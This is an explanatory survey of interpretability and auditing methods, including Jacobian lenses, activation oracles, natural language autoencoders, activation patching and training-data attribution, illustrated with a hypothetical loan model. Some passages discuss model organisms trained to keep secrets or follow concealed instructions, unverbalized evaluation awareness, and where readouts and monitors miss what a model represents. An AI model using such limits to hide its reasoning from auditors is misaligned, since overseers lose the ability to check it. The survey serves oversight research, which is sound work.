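Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for changes between layers. Any small change to an activation in the middle of a network alters the activations in the final layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of those effects, and its entries show how fast each final number changes with each earlier one. They averaged it over a thousand prompts:

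J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where t is the position of the activation in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and that in the final layer (1, 0) stands for "rugby" and (0, 1) for "soccer". If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), a middle activation of (1, 0) will lead the model to say "soccer". The logit lens would give "rugby", because it leaves the activation as it is, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens would give "soccer".

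The averaging matters because a single prompt shows only what a concept does in that prompt. The average picks out words that an activation would make the model more likely to say in many contexts, whether or not it says them in this one. In one experiment, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. During the copying, the lens gave "nine" at some middle layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word was in the sentence.

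Gurnee and colleagues claim that these verbalizable representations work somewhat like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use and that a person can report. They take no position on whether models have experiences. To test the claim about reporting, they split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part was made from a few lens directions and held 6–7% of the variance, and the other part was the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one concept for another at every position in the text. Swapping the smaller part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

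That result is also a warning to auditors, because the lens doesn't show most of what a model represents. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that required an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the readings. It appeared when they asked the model to name the part of speech. The model must have used the property in both cases, so a model can use a concept even when the word for it is absent from the readings.

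The basic lens can read only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in late layers they reduce to the model's output. The lens is also a linear approximation of a nonlinear network, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives how nonlinearity makes it deviate from the best linear reading.

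An outside test had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a specially prepared model would write a particular marker. The median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.717 with an extended list of relevant words, but only 0.531, barely better than guessing, with the readout the study labels as Anthropic's. Choosing the words afterwards has the same problem as using probes, because somebody must decide what to look for.

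### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by finetuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one, early in the network, they add an activation v_i to the oracle's own activation h_i:

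h_i′ = h_i + |h_i| · v_i / |v_i|

The fraction keeps the direction of v_i and discards its length, so that activations from any source arrive at a suitable size.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions given to a model, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third, it produced up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. This third task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

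The main tests used models that other researchers had finetuned to keep a secret. In one set, each model gives hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that follow concealed instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In both tasks, the best of those earlier methods relied on the logit lens. The third task was to discover what gender a model assumed its user to be, and the best earlier method there relied on sparse autoencoders.

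An oracle may succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the words around an activation and answering from those words. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by finetuning models on biographies of 100 fictional people, which gave each person a favourite food, a favourite sport and four other attributes. They then gave the oracle activations from the sentence "My name is", followed by a name. Reconstructing this sentence doesn't help, because it mentions none of the attributes. For three openly available models, the oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, against about 5% for untrained copies. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they did so 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore reading a little of what finetuning had put into the models. The finetuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did hardly better than chance on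 yes-or-no versions, so the activations may not have held the facts in a robust form.

Oracles are not trained to express doubt, and they answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer to someone who wanted to bypass an electronic lock, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes the standard training data and notes that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate.

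### Natural language autoencoders

Asking an oracle whether a model takes its user to be Russian suggests an answer. A natural language autoencoder gets no question. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it, z. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to lower

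L = E[|h − AR(z)|²]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The gradient can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns from reward, with −|h − AR(z)|² as its score for each text. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. It is 0 for that guess and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

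In early runs that trained directly on this objective, the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first finetune both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this stage the fraction is 0.3 to 0.4, and reward training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer still writes in the style of the summaries after reward training, so some of its apparent reports of a model's thoughts may come from how Opus imagined them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure introduces unknown biases.

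When the researchers knew what an activation should contain, they found that the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. Accuracy on one classification test, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. But throughout training, a substantial share of the explanations' claims about the text were false. For a passage about a dynasty, an explanation might include a king who does not appear in the passage. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to test whether a single claim was true.

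A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is good. The invented king's name indicates which country and century the passage is about, which helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation even though the claim is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a text can score well on reconstruction if it has enough information to identify an activation, whether or not it describes the activation correctly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time.

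Longer training doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B. All their test scores rose sharply over the first 100 steps, but scores for naming the method behind a mathematical answer and for dating a book later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) say that false claims grow under the standard training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their rate roughly flat. The two groups studied different models. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for verifiably true ones in the last 50 steps, but the explanations became vague when they applied the reward for longer.

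Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position is impractical in texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and reading only a sample of positions can miss things. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but explanations at 50 random positions revealed this suspicion less often than the text itself did.

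### Telling a reading from a guess

Oracles and verbalizers are language models, so they can produce a plausible statement about almost any activation. One check is to test what a reader could infer from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it answered more accurately from explanations of a few of its own activations than from the document. The explanations evidently contained information that Qwen could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so with the most capable models there is less room for explanations to improve on the text.

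Another check is to change the activation and keep everything else the same. If an oracle gives the same answer about activations from an unrelated document, the answer came from the question rather than the activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies this check to a method that scores phrases instead of single tokens. The paper swaps the activations while keeping the list of candidates fixed, to see whether the ranking changes with them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related check for evaluation awareness. The explanations mentioned testing more often when they pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards the idea of being tested, and less often when they pushed the other way.

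A description should also match an activation better than a similar but wrong description does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge which of two texts better matched an activation. The verbalizer's own explanation was the better match in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with fluent versions that changed a single claim to a false one. The second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hardly distinguishable from chance. The paper is a draft about one checkpoint, and it assumes that the original explanations were true, so some of the claims it altered may already have been false. The difference between the two results still matters for audits, because "this application is about a mortgage"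 and "this application is about a mortgage in the northern district" may be equally good for rebuilding an activation.

All these checks work best for claims that an auditor can compare with a text or a known fact. Claims about why a model did something are harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test as correct, then checked whether the explanations showed that the mark had caused the model's mistake. Scores on this check did not improve after the first 100 training steps, or with any of the changes to the method that helped elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If the explanation is that the loan model turned someone down because of her district, the auditor can test this hypothesis by changing what the model represents about her district and seeing whether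 the recommendation changes.

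## Testing whether a model uses what can be read from it

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Suppose one layer of the bank's loan model produced only two numbers, one for the applicant's income and one for her district, and the next step computed

score = 3 × income + 0 × district

A probe could read the district from that layer perfectly even if changing the district never changed the score. Experiments by Bernas and colleagues suggested that real networks may carry a lot of information they don't use. A model represents or believes something only if it uses that information, so the auditor has to intervene on the activation to test whether it does.

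### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tried this with five image models. They turned several requirements from Jerry Fodor's 1998 theory of concepts into four tests. The models sorted simple pictures into 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

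The models largely passed three of the tests. They named about 98% of pictures correctly in the standard version of the task. Probes trained to detect a concept such as "vertical" in some classes also detected it in new classes, though accuracy fell to about 75% when the training examples were least varied. Lovering and Pavlick could also delete the layout from a representation while leaving the shape and edge mostly readable.

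The fourth test was whether this deletion changed the model's answers. A model that has lost the layout should confuse a dax with a class that differs from it only in layout. All five models failed, because they still distinguished layouts far better than chance after the layout probe no longer could.

Perhaps the models named each picture from a separate representation of the whole combination, such as "horizontal oval", which the deletion left intact. The deletion may also have been incomplete, because it removed only the direction along which a linear classifier could best tell layouts apart, and the models could have been using a different one. Removing further directions damaged all the concepts, including those it was meant to leave intact. Lovering and Pavlick therefore left open whether the concepts had any causal role. Since then, researchers have increasingly replaced activations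 with ones from other inputs, or chosen which directions to change by their effect on the output instead of by how well a concept can be read from them.

### How to intervene

Ablation removes something from an activation. To remove a direction v of length one, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This sets the value along v to zero. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for a network, so they consider it slightly better to substitute the average value over many inputs.

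Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the size and sign of the push. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that included "not". They calculated the average difference that "not" made to the activation at the last token, then subtracted it from the activations for negated questions. In the open model Gemma 3 12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had correctly changed it.

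Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but a large enough push along any of many directions will have some effect. Yoon and colleagues' result is more convincing than most because they derived their direction from a change that negation produces, and because removing that direction also moved the later layers' activity back towards what it was without the word "not".

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the first. She then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activation carries information that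 distinguishes the two prompts.

The choice of prompts therefore determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre would locate where it processes the landmark. Neither test can detect anything its two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a place.

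### A worked example

Suppose the auditor writes two loan applications that differ only in the district. The score is the model's output for "approve" minus its output for "decline", before the softmax. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Southern application (clean) | 2.0 |
| Northern application (corrupted) | −1.0 |
| Northern application with one activation from the southern run (patched) | 1.4 |

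The fraction recovered is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8

Changing this one activation moves the model 80% of the way from its treatment of the northern applicant to its treatment of the southern one.

The result depends on how the auditor measures it. If "approve" and "decline" are the only possible answers, the probability of approval is 0.88 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.80 in the patched run, so the patch recovers 87% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If the auditor counts only decisions, recovery is 100%, because the patch changes the decision from "decline" to "approve". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices can lead to different conclusions about a model.

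Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference between the two outputs most, but it can also mislead. A patch could damage the model so much that its outputs for the two answers became equal. The score would then be 0, which counts as a recovery of 33%, even though the patch supplied no information about the southern district. The auditor should therefore also check the outputs for "approve" and "decline" separately.

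### Necessary and sufficient activations

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and the reverse patch, a corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Suppose the auditor patches the northern activation into the southern run and the score falls only from 2.0 to 1.7, a tenth of the gap between the two runs. The southern activation is then nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, perhaps because the model also infers the district from the applicant's postcode.

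Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two simple circuits, in which a component C depends on components A and B.

| Circuit | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

An auditor who tried only one direction could wrongly conclude that A has nothing to do with the behaviour.

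Sufficiency is also easy to find late in a network. An activation near the output already reflects everything the earlier layers did, so patching it can fully restore an answer without showing where the model worked the answer out.

### Backups and abnormal activations

Some components become active only when others fail. In one well-studied task, a model continues "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers disable the attention heads that normally copy the name, other heads start copying it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in score. At that rate, removing a head that contributed 2.0 to the score would lower the score by only 0.6, and an auditor might dismiss the head as unimportant. Disabling the suspected backups at the same time gives a better estimate of the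 head's contribution.

An intervention can also produce an activation unlike any that real inputs produce. The later layers weren't trained on such activations, so the output may change only because they malfunction. If the loan model declines everyone after an ablation, this doesn't show that it was using the district. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt have this effect. Patching from a real prompt tends to disturb a model less than ablation does. The auditor can also make equally large changes in random directions for comparison, and check that the model still does unrelated tasks normally.

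### Alignments that fit almost any algorithm

Researchers sometimes want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than saying that one activation matters. Under the theory of causal abstraction, this roughly requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. An interchange intervention tests this by copying the variable's value from a run on one input into a run on another.

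Take an algorithm that receives four items and computes

E₁ = (x₁ = x₂), E₂ = (x₃ = x₄), output = (E₁ = E₂)

For the items (a, a, b, c), E₁ is true and E₂ is false, so the output is "no". For another input that begins (d, e), E₁ is false. If we copy that value of E₁ into the first case, both variables are false and the output becomes "yes". We then make the corresponding swap in the part of the network that supposedly carries E₁. The network passes if its answer also changes to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of passes over many pairs of inputs.

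A variable may be spread over many units, so a method called distributed alignment search learns where to look. It transforms both activations into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, swaps some of the coordinates, and transforms the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h₁), φ(h₂)))

Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version φ is linear, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

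Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction there is always a φ that aligns the algorithm perfectly with any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, at each layer, every possible answer has some activation that would produce it. Roughly, a complicated enough φ can identify the inputs, work out what the algorithm would answer, and move the activation to a point that gives that answer. In that case φ does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

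In one set of experiments, a non-linear map φ aligned an algorithm for the task of naming the recipient with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The alignment was 100% accurate, although these models couldn't do the task. Accuracy was low on names that were not in φ's training data, so φ had apparently memorised facts about particular names.

A linear φ followed the model's own progress during training much more closely, but it too sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of such a variable, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. That gives some support to linear maps, but researchers who search mainly with linear tools would probably miss exceptions. An auditor who claims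 that a model follows an algorithm should at least report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained copy of the model and on names or districts that weren't used to fit the map.

### How models process "not gas"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods to study prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could complete this prompt by suppression, making animals in general more likely and then making amphibians less likely, or by construction, building a representation of "not an amphibian" that makes suitable answers more likely. For "not gas", suppression would make words related to gas less likely, while construction would make words like "solid" more likely.

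The researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts, one affirmative and one negated, and tested six models with roughly 7 billion parameters. The models scored the right answer higher for 91% to 96% of affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, where guessing would get 50%. Inserting "not" shifted the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so the models did detect the negation, but the shift was often too small to change which answer scored higher.

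Late attention heads seem to cause many of the errors. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads by letting them attend only to the current token and the first token of the text, which is roughly what inactive heads do. Disabling all attention from a middle layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from about 45% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so these figures somewhat overstate the improvement. The disabled heads had apparently been promoting words that often occur with the negated word, such as "frog" with "amphibian". The bank's model might similarly represent that a note withdraws an allegation against a shopkeeper and still turn the shopkeeper down.

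To find out how Llama and Mistral process negation when they do it correctly, the researchers first observed the models' activations. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the activation at the negated word. This shows only that the information had reached that position.

For causal evidence, they ran a negated prompt and, in a few neighbouring layers, replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative prompt. They held the attention patterns in other layers fixed and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. This replacement could cause a switch by adding the affirmative answer rather than by removing the negation, so they also disabled attention in the same layers, which adds nothing from the affirmative prompt. Both tests pointed to the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama, but disabling attention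 around layer 17 improved accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to list the words that these attention outputs promoted or suppressed most, and had another language model judge which were relevant. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In more than 30%, a layer suppressed a word related to the original concept. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms, and that construction is stronger.

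There is causal evidence that these layers matter, but the comparison between the two mechanisms rests only on how often recognisable words appeared. Neither intervention tests it causally by turning off construction while leaving suppression in place. The percentages also come only from negated prompts. A model might promote "America" in a question about places even without the words "not in Asia", so the same count on affirmative prompts would be a useful control.

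Yoon and colleagues intervened separately on parts of the mechanism, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, and arrived at a different account. When the question is "What is not the capital of Spain?", the heads that retrieve "Madrid" become weaker, other heads promote cities in general, and a set of individual units promotes a particular city, such as Paris. These units tend to promote similar answers whatever the question excludes, so the model doesn't build a representation of "not Madrid". When the answer they promote is the excluded one, the model is especially likely to repeat it. Both accounts could be right, since "not gas" has natural opposites and "not the capital of Spain" doesn't, but testing this would require comparing both kinds of prompt in the same model.

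This work also provides some of the causal evidence that was missing in 2022, when Lovering and Pavlick could not show that a representation of a part, such as "oval", helps to cause a response to the whole combination. Yoon and colleagues patched the routes between words and found that "not" first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. Those words then affect the last token in layers 22 to 25, while the direct route from "not" to the last token has very little effect. *How Language Models Compute Negation* similarly found that Gemma-3 and Qwen3 combine negation with the relation in the prompt before passing the result on. These findings show that the parts of a phrase causally affect the model's answer, but they cover only negation, and they come from language models rather than the image models that failed the earlier test.

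## Tracing a representation back to its training data

Interventions can show that the bank's loan model uses a direction for the applicant's district, but not where the direction came from. Suppose the model relies on the claim that northern applicants default more often. It may have learned this from repayment records, from one memo that appears in the files five hundred times, from letters by people who disliked northerners, or from loan officers who rewarded answers that turned northerners down. The finished model might look much the same in each case. Nothing in training verified the claim, so an auditor who wants to know what supports it has to examine the data and feedback the model was trained on.

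| Possible origin | An experiment that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Evidence in the repayment records | Swapping the northern and southern records and retraining reverses the claim |
| Repetition of the memo | Retraining with one copy of the memo weakens the claim |
| Imitation of the letters | Retraining without the letters weakens the claim, especially in text written in their style |
| Reward from loan officers | The claim affects recommendations only in checkpoints saved after reward training |

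Only the first origin gives any reason to think the claim is true.

Researchers call this kind of tracing "training data attribution". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that its distinctive use is explanation. But attribution does not examine the model's internal computations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers increasingly combine it with methods that do. They study the model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it using attribution or a search of the training text.

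### The effect of one training step

Retraining a large model once for every document would cost far too much, so most methods estimate a document's effect from gradients. A training step on a document z changes the weights from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g_z

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on a test item q changes by roughly the gradient of that loss, g_q, times the change in the weights:

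L_q(θ′) − L_q(θ) ≈ g_q · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_q · g_z)

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_z = (2, 1) and g_q = (0.5, 1). The dot product is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step changes the test loss by −0.02. If the loss was 1.20, it falls to 1.18, and the probability of the test answer rises from 0.301 to 0.307. A dot product of −2 would raise the loss by the same amount.

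If the test prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the model's answer is "Sydney", which is false, the documents that contributed most to that output get the highest scores.

TracIn adds up such products over training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes it as a first-order method, meaning it uses gradients but not the curvature of the loss.

### Influence functions

An auditor usually wants to know how the finished model would differ if a document had never been in the data. The sum of the steps doesn't answer this, because later training may have undone a document's effect, or other documents may have taught the same thing. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the difference with

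I(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how fast each entry of the average training gradient changes as each weight changes. It measures how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. With n training documents, removing z raises the loss on q by about I/n.

In the two-weight example, suppose H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying g_z by H⁻¹ gives (2/4, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2), and the dot product with g_q is 0.25 + 2 = 2.25. The two weights contributed equally to the plain dot product, but the second accounts for almost all of the corrected score, because the rest of the data would keep the first nearly unchanged if z were removed.

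For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse directly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three approximations. GradSim leaves out the curvature and compares gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among gradients, and K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with a product of much smaller matrices.

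The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers rarely train networks that far. Removing one document may also be the wrong test, because if fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them barely changes the model, even if it learned the fact entirely from those fifty.

### Checking attribution by retraining

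Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the documents with high scores are the ones the model learned from. They trained one small model on the full training text and another on a copy from which they had removed every sentence they could find with a certain property. For attribution they used only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had presumably taught the first model those answers. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly.

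The results varied with what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25, a standard search method that matches words, reached 100%. For facts such as the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country. These scores also depended on comparing the right answer with a matched wrong one, which an auditor often won't have.

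In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities. This may not be an error in the method. Removing the sentences that mentioned both entities, and many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the corpus. The model may have learned much of its apparent knowledge from how often a name occurs, or from related facts, in which case that knowledge has no short list of sources. The study used small models and a single training run for each setting.

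Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, invented facts so that they would know the true sources. They finetuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about, for example, a made-up function that always returns the same value. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, found 70% of the true sources when one document stated each fact and 45% when fifty did. TRAK, another method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25, which matches keywords, did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

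Part of the problem is the loss itself. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) ∇(−ln(p / (1 − p)))

The gradient of the usual loss on a token is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When a model has learned a fact thoroughly, p may be 0.99 and the factor only 0.01, so the words that state the fact contribute very little to the document's gradient and the other words dominate it. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the log-odds of the correct token and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult setting, these changes raised the share of sources recovered from 1%, with a plain gradient product, to 100%.

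They also removed top-ranked documents from an older collection of facts and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 8% when they chose documents using TRAK's usual scores and by 40% when they used TRAK with the log-odds. This is causal evidence about the removed documents as a group, but not about each one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes, so an auditor should treat a ranking as a hypothesis until someone tests it by retraining the model.

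### Attributing an internal state

An auditor may want the origin of an internal state, not of an answer. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the test loss with a function f that measures what a chosen part of the model does, and use only the weights of that part:

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The minus sign is there because f is high when the part works well, whereas the loss is high when an answer is bad. For the loan model, f could measure how clearly a state separates northern from southern applicants.

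Chen and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The researchers scored training samples by their influence on these heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models without the most influential samples, removing up to a tenth of the samples. This made the heads form later or more weakly, while repeating the influential samples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were repetitive XML or LaTeX, and some were meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

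But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all these runs, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally form. The selected samples affected how fast the heads formed, but not whether they formed. Most of the training documents may each contribute a little to a state like this.

Chen and colleagues give only illustrative examples for sparse autoencoder features, and they did not retrain the larger models they studied, which had 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their work is good evidence about a simple copying mechanism, but it doesn't show that the method can find the source of a concept like district. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) addresses broader behaviours. It fits a simple policy to a model's features and attributes changes in that policy to individual training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues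 also report that, in work by Kowal and colleagues on traits, scores based on the usual loss tended to find examples that shared general concepts with the test question, while scores based on a measure of the trait found relevant examples more directly.

### Text matching

A much simpler approach is to search the training text for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. They sort every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. For each answer, it does the following:

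1. It finds the longest passages that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 460 tokens keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by BM25.

Finding training documents that match an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the claim from thousands of paraphrases and written the same sentence without that document. The document may also quote the sentence only to deny it.

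The cause can also be a training document that doesn't match the model's output verbatim. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace performed much worse than another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens when the names in the code had changed, because each new name interrupts the match. In a more extreme case, a model came to prefer cats after finetuning only on sequences of numbers, so searching those sequences for "cat" would find nothing.

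### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

An auditor could still detect that preference by comparing the model with its earlier version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for the cat model and 32 others in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some had learned invented facts about subjects such as baking, some had been trained on bad advice, and some had learned to keep a word secret.

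They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference

δ = h_finetuned − h_original

over all the texts, using a middle layer. They then turned δ into words by inserting it into a prompt, and also added multiples of it to the finetuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the words included "Culinary", and its answers to unrelated requests turned into recipes.

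Given these results and five chances to question the models, an automated investigator identified at least the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of them. It recognised the preference for cats from the results alone. Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39% of the models, even with fifty chances to question them.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every finetuning document concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always giving baking-related text a slightly higher probability. When they removed δ from three models' activations, the loss on finetuning documents rose in all three, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two. Adding ordinary text to the finetuning data greatly weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject, though some of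 the models also learned the false facts less well.

This makes the method less promising for broad training. When Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions, they found no clear trace of the training in most of the results. In one model, δ produced Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance", but the researchers couldn't check whether these reflected the training because the model's developer had not released the data. The comparison also reveals only a theme, so an auditor can't use it to identify the training documents or tell whether they asserted or refuted a claim. For broader training, an auditor could use a crosscoder to compare individual features across checkpoints, but this wouldn't identify the documents or their stance either.

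### Provenance as audit evidence

To show that certain files gave the loan model its claim about northerners, an auditor would ideally retrain it twice, once without those files and once without an equal number of random files. The claim would need to weaken in the first run and change little in the second. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would help rule out chance. A ranking or a text match is useful mainly for choosing which files to remove.

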